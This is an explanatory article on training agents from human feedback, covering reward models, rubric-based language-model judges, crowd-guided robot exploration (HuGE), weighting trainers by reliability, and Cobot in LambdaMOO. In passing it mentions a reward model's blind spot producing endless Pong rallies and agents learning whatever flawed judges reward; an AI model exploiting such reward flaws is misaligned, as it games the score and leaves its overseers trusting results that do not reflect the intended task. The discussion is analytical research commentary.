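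Evaluating each agent also took the team about 2,200 live episodes, or more than 180 hours. They found that having people rate recorded attempts at fixed scenarios was over six times faster. The raters were right close to 90% of the time, and Google DeepMind (2022) reported a correlation of 0.81 between the results of this method and those of live testing. That is good enough to discard weak agents quickly, though perhaps not to choose between two strong ones.

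Abramson and colleagues expected agents to need less human data if they started from models trained on internet data. DeepMind has since used its Gemini language model in SIMA 2, an agent that can solve problems in several virtual worlds, according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

### Requests that nobody judged

Training on thousands of tasks is practical only if the reward model can score requests that no annotator has seen. During training, the agent's reward rose about as much on unfamiliar episodes as on familiar ones. But the reward model produced those scores, so the rise shows that the agent learned to get higher scores on new requests, not that the scores were right.

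The live test is better evidence, because people made up new requests and judged the results themselves. Agents also did things the researchers had not anticipated, such as building a row of objects in two alternating colours. But the requests mostly combined familiar words, objects and rooms in new ways. The 2021 agent could not handle a new noun or verb until it had seen examples. The reward model began as a copy of an imitation agent, so it probably had the same gap and would not have recognised a correctly lifted drum.

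Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model was also unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour, the weakness behind the endless rallies in Pong.

They also worry that the method makes agents short-sighted. If an agent has to empty a box to reach the toy at the bottom, an annotator may mark each discarded object as a mistake, and the agent then learns not to empty boxes. The team's discount factor of 0.96 per step may add to this, because it makes a reward 17 steps away count for only half as much as an immediate one.

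### Checklists in place of judges

People can spend less time judging if they write down what a good result must include and have a language model check each attempt against this list, called a rubric. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a language model to build small interactive web applications. The model wrote eight applications for each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Each training step covered 64 requests, or 512 applications, which would take people about 46 hours to judge at BASALT's pace.

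People wrote the general rules for making a rubric, and a language model applied them to each request. It first expanded the request to settle anything ambiguous, then split it into separate requirements. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the finished code and listed the faults. An application with invalid code got a reward of 0, and one that the judge expected to fail when run got 0.1. All others started at 1 and lost 0.8 times the sum of these penalties, down to a floor just above 0.2:

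| Type of requirement | Missing | Seriously wrong | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Correct rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visual effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Jin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented fault in a poker quiz. The code counts a question as answered only when the player gets it right, so the accuracy display ignores wrong answers. This is a seriously wrong rule, which carries a penalty of 0.12, so the reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.904.

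The judge also flagged the lines of code that caused the mistakes. If an application scored below its group's average, training penalised those lines three times as strongly as the rest. If it scored above average, training reinforced the other lines slightly more than the flagged ones, which avoided giving extra credit to the mistakes.

Before this training, the model passed 26.85% of the tasks in the MiniAppBench test. A reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise raised this only to 27.00%, presumably because all eight attempts at a request often scored zero. The graded reward raised the pass rate to 33.00%, and locating the faulty code raised it to 41.25%.

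The gains were uneven, though. The pass rate on practical tools, one of the six categories, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. MiniAppBench also shares some authors with the training paper. On ArtifactsBench, a test from a different group, the score rose less, by 4.48 points to 76.19.

Jin and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with people. The judge also never runs the application, so it must infer from the code whether a button will work. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) describes a judge that plays browser games and evaluates them using rubrics written by people. Across 200 games, it agreed with human judges on 87.9% of individual requirements, while the humans agreed with each other on 91.4%. The agreement rate suggests a model can apply a clear checklist nearly as consistently as a person, but it can't show that the checklist covers what players care about.

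### Who decides what goes on the list

Rubrics make some human choices easier to inspect. Annotators in the Playhouse never had to say how much worse dropping the duck was than entering the wrong room. In Jin and colleagues' table, a missing core feature is penalized as much as 17 or 18 minor visual flaws, and anyone who thinks that's wrong can argue for a different number. But the same nine penalties applied to all 3,626 requests used in this stage of training, whether the user wanted a game or a calculator.

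The models make some of the choices. In the poker example, the language model classified only one of the 17 requirements as a core feature, the menu for choosing a difficulty level. It classified displaying the five cards as a rule. A poker quiz would therefore lose more for lacking a difficulty menu than for not displaying the cards, although a quiz without cards would probably fail other requirements too.

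The researchers told the model to fill gaps in the request with common, testable defaults, and to remove or play down words such as "creative" and "beautiful" unless the user had explicitly required those qualities. This may be their most important choice, and it comes before the judging starts. They wanted differences in reward to reflect the quality of the work, not different readings of the request. The scores become more consistent because the task becomes less open-ended. Someone who asks for a beautiful poker quiz may get one that keeps time and counts correctly but isn't beautiful, because this training did little to reward beauty.

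## A robot guided by 109 volunteers: Human Guided Exploration

In the Playhouse and the video-clip experiments, people's judgements became the reward, so an agent learned the wrong thing when its judges were wrong. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) tried to make crowd feedback safer by keeping it out of the reward. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people's answers influence only where a robot explores. The robot learns how to act from recordings of its own attempts.

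Torne and colleagues point out that a reward function normally both defines success and gives the agent hints about how to get there. In HuGE, the researchers define success with a goal state, such as a kitchen in which three particular doors are open. A program can easily check this, but a robot arm that moves at random will almost never open all three doors. Volunteers who know nothing about robots supply the hints.

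### Choosing where to start

A volunteer sees pictures of two states the robot has reached, along with the goal, and clicks the one closer to the goal. She can also click "I don't know". If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the system skips the questions and continues training.

A neural network called the goal selector learns from these answers. It takes in a state and a goal and puts out an estimated distance d between them. This is a measure of progress, and it can be large even if the robot is physically near its goal but on the wrong side of a wall. Training fits the distances with the Bradley-Terry formula:

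P(people call A closer than B) = exp(−d(A)) / (exp(−d(A)) + exp(−d(B)))

The minus signs are there because a small d means a state is close to the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* leaves them out of this formula but includes them in the next one. If "preferred" means "closer" in both places, as the paper's wording suggests, the formula without minus signs gives preferred states large distances, and the robot would avoid them. The omission is presumably a slip in the notation, since the method works. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, a 2023 follow-up by much the same team (Balsells, Torne and colleagues), includes the minus signs in both formulas.

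Before each attempt, the system picks one of the states the robot has already visited as a starting point for exploration. It picks state s with probability

P(s) = exp(−α d(s)) / (the sum of exp(−α d) over all visited states)

The number α sets how heavily the system relies on the goal selector. Suppose the robot has visited three states in the kitchen. In state A two of the three doors are open, in B one is open, and in C all three are shut. The goal selector estimates their distances as 1, 2 and 3.

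| α | Chance of starting from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

With α at 0, the system ignores the volunteers and picks at random. Higher values save time if the volunteers are right, but make their mistakes more harmful. For example, if people's answers led the goal selector to swap the distances of A and C, the robot would still start from A about once in 11 attempts with α at 1, but only about once in 425 with α at 3.

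### Learning from wherever the robot ends up

The policy now tries to return to the chosen state, which Torne and colleagues call a breadcrumb. Once the robot arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it takes random actions for a while. This may bring it to new states, which are added to the list for volunteers to compare.

The policy learns through hindsight relabelling, a technique that predates HuGE. If the robot sets out to open the microwave and opens the sliding cabinet instead, the recording of that failed attempt still shows how to open the cabinet, so the system relabels it with that goal. The system also treats each state the robot reached along the way as a goal for the steps before it. If the robot was in state 10 of a recording and later reached state 25, the action it took in state 10 becomes an example of what to do there to reach state 25. An attempt of 50 steps can yield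 more than 1,200 such examples. Training then makes the policy more likely to take the recorded action when it is in that state and has that goal.

This step doesn't use the volunteers' answers, and nobody has to judge whether the attempt was good. The examples are always correct about where the robot ended up, but the robot may learn a roundabout route from them.

An agent trained with hindsight relabelling alone often explores too little. Torne and colleagues illustrate this with a floor plan of nine rooms, where the agent starts in the middle and has to reach the room above. An agent that had learned only from the places it happened to reach kept walking into the wall between the two rooms. Another agent, which always returned to the places it had visited least, reached the room above only after going through every other room. With HuGE's comparisons, the agent took the right path much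 sooner.

### Hints compared with rewards

Torne and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with a program in place of the volunteers. The program answered each comparison using a handwritten formula for the distance to the goal. The team could therefore use the same information in three ways: as hints for HuGE, as comparisons for training a reward model in the manner of Christiano and colleagues, or directly as a reward. The table gives the distance from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own scale, and lower is better.

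| Task | HuGE | Reward model trained on comparisons | Formula used as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Push a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Open three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Build a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did best on every task except the maze. The gap is widest in the two building tasks, where a robot has to place several pieces in the right order. An agent that maximises a reward can get stuck at a point where every small change lowers its score, even if the goal is elsewhere. HuGE keeps exploring from several places, so a misleading peak in the goal selector's estimates only slows it down. The comparison somewhat favors HuGE, though, because the researchers didn't refine the formula, and an engineer who wanted to use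 it as a reward would have done so.

Learning a goal selector also reduced the number of labels needed. An older method had a person pick the state to explore from and didn't generalise from those choices. In the four-room task, HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than this method when people gave feedback every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when they gave it every 500. With gaps that long, the older method failed in three runs out of four, whereas the goal selector could keep rating new states between rounds of feedback.

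### What the 109 volunteers did

The crowd experiment used a simulated robot arm and kitchen. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 acquaintances of their collaborators. The volunteers were unpaid and could take part on a phone at any time of day. They lived in 13 countries, though 78 were in the United States or Spain, and nearly half were between 18 and 24. Each watched a video of a successful attempt, then compared pairs of pictures, ideally 30, which took less than two minutes on average.

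The crowd gave 2,678 labels, about 25 each. The robot learned to open the three doors, and it learned faster than it had with the program's answers. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the program's simple formula. People's answers also worked better than a program's in 2017 with the four-legged robot Ant, whose judges had been told to favour an upright posture.

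The researchers repeated the experiment with four annotators, who gave 1,670 labels, or more than 400 each. The crowd's robot did better again. But the crowd had also given 60% more labels, so we can't tell whether the number of people made a difference. Testing that would require two groups that gave equal numbers of labels. Torne and colleagues conclude only that more varied feedback doesn't seem to do harm.

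Even that applies to a fairly easy crowd, whose mistakes were mostly random. The volunteers were friends of friends, had all seen a video of the right answer, and had no reason to want anything other than open doors.

### Two tasks on a real robot

*New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, a news article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, links the 109 volunteers to tests on real robot arms. But according to the paper, a single annotator provided the labels for each of those tests.

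In one test, a robot arm learned to pick up socks and put them in the right place with about 130 labels. Training took 20 hours according to the paper's main text and about 30 according to its appendix. In the other test, an arm learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board in about 6 hours, with 150 labels. Two people rated the drawings from 0 to 10 because there was no formula for scoring them. At the volunteers' pace, one person could provide either set of labels in about ten minutes.

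These numbers are impressive next to the 10,000 hours of play behind the Playhouse agent's tower-building, although the robot's tasks are much narrower. The robot also started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task, which the researchers used to train both the policy, by imitation, and the goal selector. Later moments in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones, so a recording of 20 states gives the goal selector 190 comparisons without anyone answering a question.

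The researchers also had to return everything to its place between attempts. A mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners, and a script had the arm wipe the board. Without these resets, the robot may be unable to return to the earlier state it has chosen. If it has pushed a sock off the table, a state with the sock in the middle may look promising but is out of reach. Balsells and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate how often the robot has reached each candidate state from its present one. The system discards candidates below a threshold and chooses among the rest by estimated distance. The robot also practises in both directions, opening a cabinet and then closing it. In the version without resets, workers on Mechanical Turk made the comparisons.

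### Does wrong feedback only slow the robot down?

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing feedback hampers exploration but the policy will still converge on the best solution. The logic is sound as far as it goes. The policy learns only from what actually happened, and every visited state keeps some chance of being the next starting point. So a robot given bad advice should eventually reach the goal, and it will then be able to return there.

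The experimental support comes from the four-room task with synthetic feedback. The researchers added random noise to the distances that the program used for its answers. The agent took longer as the noise increased, but it still succeeded. At a noise level of 1, the goal selector ended up with three peaks, only one of them at the goal, and the policy learned to reach all three.

If that noise level of 1 is the standard deviation and each state gets its own error, the program still picks the right one of two states a room apart about 64% of the time. The noise is large, since the whole distance from start to goal was about 1.6, but the errors point in no particular direction, so with enough answers they tend to cancel out, as with Condorcet's juries. The test doesn't cover judges who share a mistake, like those fooled by the hovering hand. Their answers would keep sending the robot back to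 the same useless state.

The claim also depends on the robot finding the goal in a practical amount of time. The drawing task took 12 steps with five possible actions at each, and only one sequence was right, because any wrong stroke leaves a mark. That makes about 244 million possible sequences, and a robot that tried a new one every second would need almost eight years to get through them all. With perfect advice about which half-finished drawings were on track, it could work out the sequence one step at a time, in 60 tries at most. With consistently bad advice, the robot would in practice never learn a task like this, whatever would happen given unlimited time. The four-room task is a much easier test, because an agent that wanders at random has a reasonable chance of reaching the last room.

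The other condition is that the researchers had already fixed the goal. If half the volunteers had wanted the microwave to stay shut, their answers would have drawn the robot away from the states it needed to practise and slowed its learning. A shut microwave still would not have counted as success, because the system had the goal state from the researchers and would have kept commanding the policy to reach it. When a crowd also chooses the goal, no fixed target limits the damage from its votes.

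A fixed goal also restricts what people can teach. A volunteer can say that a cup is closer to the right spot on the desk, but she can't tell the robot to put it down gently. Hindsight relabelling gives a slammed cup the same credit as a carefully placed one if both end up in the same position. Preferences about how the robot does the job would have to be expressed in the goal state, and many can't be.

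Crowd guidance can also cause problems besides slower learning, because the policy learns to reach whatever states the crowd leads it to, including undesirable ones. This is harmless in simulation, but a real arm that spends an afternoon exploring from the edge of a table full of glasses will do some damage before it reaches the goal.

### Some people train agents better than others

HuGE treats all volunteers' answers alike. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) studied how much trainers differ. They recruited 50 adults with no experience of the task and had each train agents in three computer games: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching another player in a maze.

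Their method adds human feedback directly to the agent's reward, which HuGE avoids. The participant watched the agent play and moved her mouse up or down a scale to show how well it was doing. At every moment, the system added this rating, between −1 and 1, to the reward from the game. The maze games gave 10 points for success and took away 1 point for each step, so without her ratings the agent had little guidance. Meanwhile, a reward model learned from her ratings. After up to ten minutes she stopped, and the reward model supplied the ratings for another ten.

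The average agent did much better in the two mazes than one trained on the game's reward alone, and about the same in bowling. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gain in success rate was 30%.

Before the games, the participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction time, mental rotation of shapes and memory for a maze. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Mental rotation and a similar puzzle about fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, but a correlation can't be higher than 1, so the strength of the link is unclear. The reported p-value of 0.001, if correct, suggests there was some link.

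A poor score may also reflect the system as much as the person. People take time to react, so the system assumed that each rating referred to what the agent had been doing one second earlier, or two seconds in bowling. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves, and used the same ones for everybody. If a participant took two seconds to react in a maze, the system would have matched her ratings to the wrong moments, even if her judgement was excellent. Faster participants did train better agents in the chasing game, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because their ratings were better matched to the agent's actions. A delay measured for each person might have removed part of the difference.

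Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings of these 50 people. They argue that trainers' standards change during a session. For example, a participant may reward an agent in the first minutes for moving at all, and later penalise it for moving without purpose. Their evidence is that clips measured as similar by an image-recognition network often received very different ratings. This is consistent with changing standards, but inattention would produce much the same pattern.

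To fix this, they compare ratings only if they were close together in time. Within a window of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, the system turns each pair into a preference comparison, giving 45 comparisons per window. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Ji and Chen then train one reward model per participant, combine the models' votes on each pair of clips, and train a final reward model on the result. They report that agents trained on this final model outperformed even those trained on an expert-written reward.

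### Working out whom to trust

A vote gives careless people as much influence as careful ones. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) try to weight each trainer's feedback by how reliable that trainer is. They build on Advise, an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013.

In Advise, a trainer looks at an action the agent took and says "right" or "wrong". The algorithm assumes that she gives the correct answer with probability C, her consistency. If Δ is the number of times she has called an action right minus the number of times she has called it wrong, the action gets a weight of

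(C / (1 − C))^Δ

The agent multiplies this weight by the probability its own policy gave the action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The policy still learns from an ordinary reward function, so human feedback supplements the reward.

One "right" multiplies an action's weight by 9 if the trainer's C is 0.9, but by only 1.5 if it is 0.6. At 0.5 her answers have no effect, because they are no more accurate than a coin toss. Below 0.5 they count in reverse. A trainer with a C of 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so her praise is evidence against an action.

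Suppose an agent is undecided between turning left and turning right. A trainer with a C of 0.9 praises left, while two others, with 0.8 and 0.6, praise right. A majority vote would send it right. Under the formula, left has a weight of 9 and right has a weight of 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the agent turns left 60% of the time. If a fourth trainer with a C of 0.3 also praises left, left's weight falls to about 3.9, and the agent turns left only 39% of the time.

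The original algorithm needed to know C in advance and allowed for only one trainer. Erskine and colleagues estimate C for several trainers at once, without knowing the correct answers. Their system starts with the policy's current probability that each action is the best one. If that probability is 70%, a trainer's judgment that the action is right counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of a wrong one. The system adds these up to estimate each trainer's consistency. It then reweights everyone's feedback, which updates the probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

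It also starts by assuming that every trainer is reliable, as if it had already seen 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones from each. This keeps a few unlucky answers from sharply lowering a good trainer's estimated consistency, but it also means that a bad trainer's estimate falls slowly. For someone who is right only 30% of the time, the estimate after 100 answers would still be (90 + 30) / 200, or 60%, even if the system could tell exactly which answers were wrong. It would take about 200 answers for the estimate to fall to 50%, at which point her praise would stop counting in an action's favour. In a crowd like HuGE's, where people gave about 25 answers each, the system would learn very little about individuals.

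Erskine and colleagues tested the estimates in a small version of the game Pac-Man. One agent always assumed that its trainer had a C of 0.8, while the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. It did very well when that was correct and poorly otherwise. An agent that estimated C did well in all four cases, though never quite as well as the first agent did with the correct value.

### Asking about the uncertain actions

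The second part of the method chooses which actions to ask the trainers about. After an attempt, the system uses the trainers' feedback and the rewards so far to estimate how likely each action it took was to be the best one available. It then asks about the actions with the least certain estimates.

With four possible actions, an action is most uncertain when its chance of being best is 25%, the same as a blind guess. Erskine and colleagues give such an action an uncertainty score of 1. An action with a 90% chance of being best scores about 0.22, so the trainers are much less likely to see it.

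They tried this on several grid games and on a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decides how much insulin to give. Five trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, each gave feedback about 10% of the time. The table shows how much of the time three virtual patients' blood sugar stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
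|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask added another 5 to 8 percentage points. In the grid games, this helped most when the agent had to pass through a few narrow gaps to win. It made almost no difference in the taxi game, where many routes were good enough. When several actions are equally good, the system will be uncertain which is best, but learning the answer does little to improve its play.

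The experiments used simulated trainers instead of people. Each was a copy of a controller or policy that already did the task well, with random errors added, and Erskine and colleagues say that real use would require tests against hostile trainers. Random errors are easier for this method to handle than deliberate or shared ones. A hostile person could answer honestly until the system rated her as reliable, then lie about the few actions she cared about. Honest trainers who share a misconception would make one another look reliable, and a lone trainer who saw the problem would lose influence for disagreeing with them. The game's own reward can partly correct this, but that works only when someone can write a reward for the task.

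The formula also cannot represent a trainer who wants something different from the others. Suppose most of a robot's trainers praise it for putting a cup within easy reach, but one wants the cup kept well away from her papers. Even if she answers every question carefully and never contradicts herself, the system would rate her as usually wrong. Once its estimate of her consistency fell below 0.5, it would count her approval of a spot as evidence against putting the cup there.

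## One agent rewarded and punished by 254 people: Cobot in LambdaMOO

In an experiment in 2000, a program called Cobot learned from any user of the online chat world LambdaMOO who chose to reward or punish it. The experimenters assumed that trainers want different things and that an agent should keep track of who wants what. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give the fullest account in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*.

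### A regular in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Users type commands to walk through the rooms of a mansion, talk to others in the same room, and hug, kick or comfort one another. Users built most of the world, including many of these commands. The Living Room, one of its main public spaces, usually had between five and twenty people in it.

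Cobot joined in September 1999 and at first only responded to people. Its main service was social statistics, such as telling a user whom she interacted with most. When the team at AT&T Labs added this feature, the share of the room's activity directed at Cobot rose from 3 events per thousand to more than 50, over twice the figure for the next most popular resident. People were therefore already interacting with Cobot often when the team switched on its learning on 10 May 2000.

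From then on, Cobot also did something unprompted every few minutes. It chose from nine actions:

- stay silent
- announce that it wanted to discuss sport
- announce that it wanted to discuss politics
- quote a sentence from the sports pages of the *Boston Globe*
- quote a sentence from the paper's political pages
- start a "roll call" using a noun from the recent conversation
- start a roll call using a verb phrase from the recent conversation
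- comment on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet"
- introduce two people it had never seen interact

Roll calls were a LambdaMOO joke. Someone sick of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce a "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would answer.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The system also counted some of LambdaMOO's everyday gestures as feedback, with a hug as praise and a spank as criticism, but gave them less weight than the explicit commands. People had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them.

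Cobot applied any feedback it received to its most recent unprompted action. This caused some errors because Cobot also answered questions between these actions. A user who hugged it for a witty answer could instead reward a roll call from two minutes earlier.

### A separate policy for each user

Isbell and colleagues trained a separate policy for each user, using only that user's rewards and punishments, although the simplest design would have been one policy trained on everyone's feedback. Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the people in the room.

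A single policy would have had to learn from feedback that it matters who is present. About 250 users could each be present or absent, which makes 2^250 possible audiences, and Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. Cobot also had to learn quickly, because people would soon stop training it if they saw no result. The team also expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest, and didn't want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone.

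The policies could also depend on circumstances, such as how busy the room was, how many of the user's usual companions were there, and whether somebody had recently started a roll call. Every policy began with all nine actions equally likely.

Suppose Ana loves roll calls, and her policy picks one 99% of the time. Ben has no preference, so his policy picks one of the two kinds of roll call two times in nine, or 22% of the time. If Cobot averages their policies, it will start a roll call 61% of the time when both are present. An agent that doesn't know who is in the room, adds up all the rewards it has ever received, and always takes the action with the highest total would start a roll call every time, because Ben's rewards don't favour any action and Ana's favour roll calls.

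| Who is in the room | Share of roll calls, averaged policies | Share of roll calls, pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 99% | 100% |
| Ana and Ben | 61% | 100% |
| Ana and nine people like Ben | 30% | 100% |
| Ben alone | 22% | 100% |

If Ben doesn't care, the pooled reward arguably works better while Ana is there, because she gets what she wants and he loses nothing. But his flat policy could also mean that he is new, likes variety, or finds Cobot irritating and doesn't bother to train it. The pooled agent also keeps starting roll calls after Ana has left.

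A flat policy also favors interruption, because silence is only one of the nine actions. In this simplified version, Ben's vote goes to some kind of interruption eight times out of nine, even if he would prefer a quiet room.

### Votes that depend on who else is present

Averaging only roughly describes how Cobot combined its users' policies. For the details, Isbell and colleagues cite *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) by Shelton, a member of the team. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system where each resident gives feedback with a dial. If one resident habitually turns the dial twice as far as another, she shouldn't get twice the control. Rewards from different people aren't comparable, but each person's own rewards show which of two policies she prefers, so Shelton gives everyone present an equal vote.

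Votes learned directly from feedback cause trouble when people come and go. Suppose there are only two actions, roll calls and comments. Ana wants only roll calls, and Ben wants an even mix. If each vote matches what its owner wants, Cobot will start a roll call 75% of the time. Ben can correct this by punishing roll calls until his whole vote goes to comments, which brings roll calls down to the 50% he wanted. But when Ana leaves, Cobot will only make comments, even though Ben wants an even mix.

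Shelton's solution stores each person's preferences separately from her votes. The algorithm estimates a person's ideal policy from the rewards she gave while the agent followed various policies. It then calculates votes for whoever is present, adjusting them until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could get a better result by changing only her own vote. When Ana leaves, the algorithm recalculates the votes, and Ben gets his even mix without retraining anything.

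Shelton's claim that this also ensures nobody could do better by lying about what she wants seems too strong. If Ana gives misleading rewards, the algorithm will recalculate Ben's vote as well as hers, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out her gaining from this. The paper offers no separate proof of the claim.

One of his simulations shows why simple averaging can fail when an agent has to carry out a plan. The agent moves along a corridor with a one-way door at each end, and both doors lead back to the middle. One source rewards it for using the left door, and the other rewards it for using the right. An agent that averages the two ideal policies wanders back and forth around the middle, because the votes conflict at every step. An agent that maximises the total reward picks one door and never uses the other. With Shelton's method, most of each source's vote goes to the decision at the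 middle of the corridor, so the agent picks a side at random there and then goes straight to the door.

Programs supplied the rewards in these tests, so the preferences were fixed and the answers consistent. Most of Cobot's actions were also single remarks, and averaging causes fewer problems for those than it does in the corridor.

### Most users barely trained it

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions under the learning system, or about one every three and a half minutes. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, roughly 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594, nearly a fifth of the actions that received feedback. Voluntary participation is often this uneven, and heavy users also matter in the case of robots trained by a Twitch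 audience.

User M wanted roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M picked them 99% of the time. When User M was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls, and it shifted back when User M left. User S, who responded to 69 actions, preferred comments about the room. The policy for User S picked these 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a user with no preferences.

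For most people, Cobot's policy stayed close to where it had started. They had given too little feedback for Cobot to detect a strong preference, and may not have had one. The equal vote limited User M's influence over them, but few of them trained Cobot enough to have much influence themselves.

Some of the more active users' preferences depended on the situation. User O seemed to object to roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its private room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently wanting it to behave differently than in the Living Room. A policy trained on pooled feedback would probably have blurred these differences.

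### Why reward fell while Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, went down. The total amount of feedback, counting both praise and punishment, also fell.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tastes drifted. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a joke that was funny in May could be annoying by September. The researchers had seen people tire of many other objects there, but found the change hard to measure. The second is that satisfied users stopped responding. Users M and S gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot was learning to do what they had rewarded.

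Suppose Cobot takes 100 actions in front of Ana before it has learned anything, and 22 of them are roll calls. She rewards every roll call, for an average reward of 0.22 per action. Some months later, 99 of every 100 actions are roll calls, but she now rewards only one in ten of them, so the average is about 0.10. The average has more than halved even though Cobot does what she likes more than four times as often, so an engineer who chose between the two versions by average reward would pick the untrained one.

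We can't tell from the data how much of the silence was satisfaction. The policy Cobot learned for User M closely matched that user's past rewards, so Cobot had clearly learned something. But the match would look much the same if User M had grown bored of roll calls in August and stopped paying attention. We can't tell from a policy fitted to old feedback whether the person still wants the same thing, and the researchers don't report asking.

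Trying to recover lost feedback can hurt an agent's performance. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier study in which researchers deliberately made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent's performance suffered.

A better approach is to work out what each person's silence means. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that people use different training strategies, and that some use silence to show whether an action was right or wrong. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and punishes only 20% of wrong ones. If half of all actions are correct, an action she met with silence has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the two rates were swapped, it would have an 80% chance of being right. In the Living Room, silence could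 also mean that someone was busy talking to a friend.

The meaning of praise can also change. In experiments reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people's ratings depended on how the agent was currently behaving, which fits Ji and Chen's point about trainers' shifting standards. If people stop praising an action because they have come to expect it, an algorithm that treats each rating as the action's permanent value will lower its estimate of that value. The paper introduces COACH, an algorithm that can learn from such shifting feedback, and uses it to teach several behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

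### What people mean by a reward

Cobot's users had a reward command but no instructions on how to teach with it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied what people try to communicate through a control like this. In their game, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot must learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven.

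Eighteen people trained the robot by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object to make the message about that object. The learning algorithm still treated every message as an ordinary reward, but the researchers recorded the clicks to see what people had in mind. All but one of the participants taught the robot the task.

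Participants were told that their messages were feedback, but many used them to suggest what the robot should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues argue that this can only have been guidance, because an empty bowl on a shelf isn't an achievement to reward. For eight people, fewer than half of their messages about objects were about the last object the robot had used.

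The algorithm could not interpret a reward as a hint about what to do next. If the robot had just turned away from the table and someone rewarded the bowl, meaning "pick that up", the robot learned that turning away was good. Cobot would have made the same mistake if a user had typed "reward" hoping for a roll call.

On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was far from behaving correctly. Some told the researchers they thought it would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on negative messages because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

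Too much praise can trap an agent in a loop that keeps earning rewards but never reaches the goal. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) tested this in a small game with TAMER, a method that learns only from human rewards. The robot did badly when two-thirds of its feedback was positive, slightly below the average share in Sophie's Kitchen. The study ran only three trials, so its numbers are weak evidence. To prevent such loops, the researchers inserted some negative feedback at random.

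Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users did. Instead, the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they had gradually realised their feedback was working. They had also noticed that messages about particular objects had no special effect, and many stopped sending them.

This is compatible with the results from LambdaMOO. Participants in Sophie's Kitchen trained the robot in a single session, had one clear goal, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake it could bake. They also stopped when they felt it had learned enough, which is about when a satisfied user of Cobot would have stopped giving feedback. People may well give more feedback once they see that teaching works, then give less once the agent does what they want.

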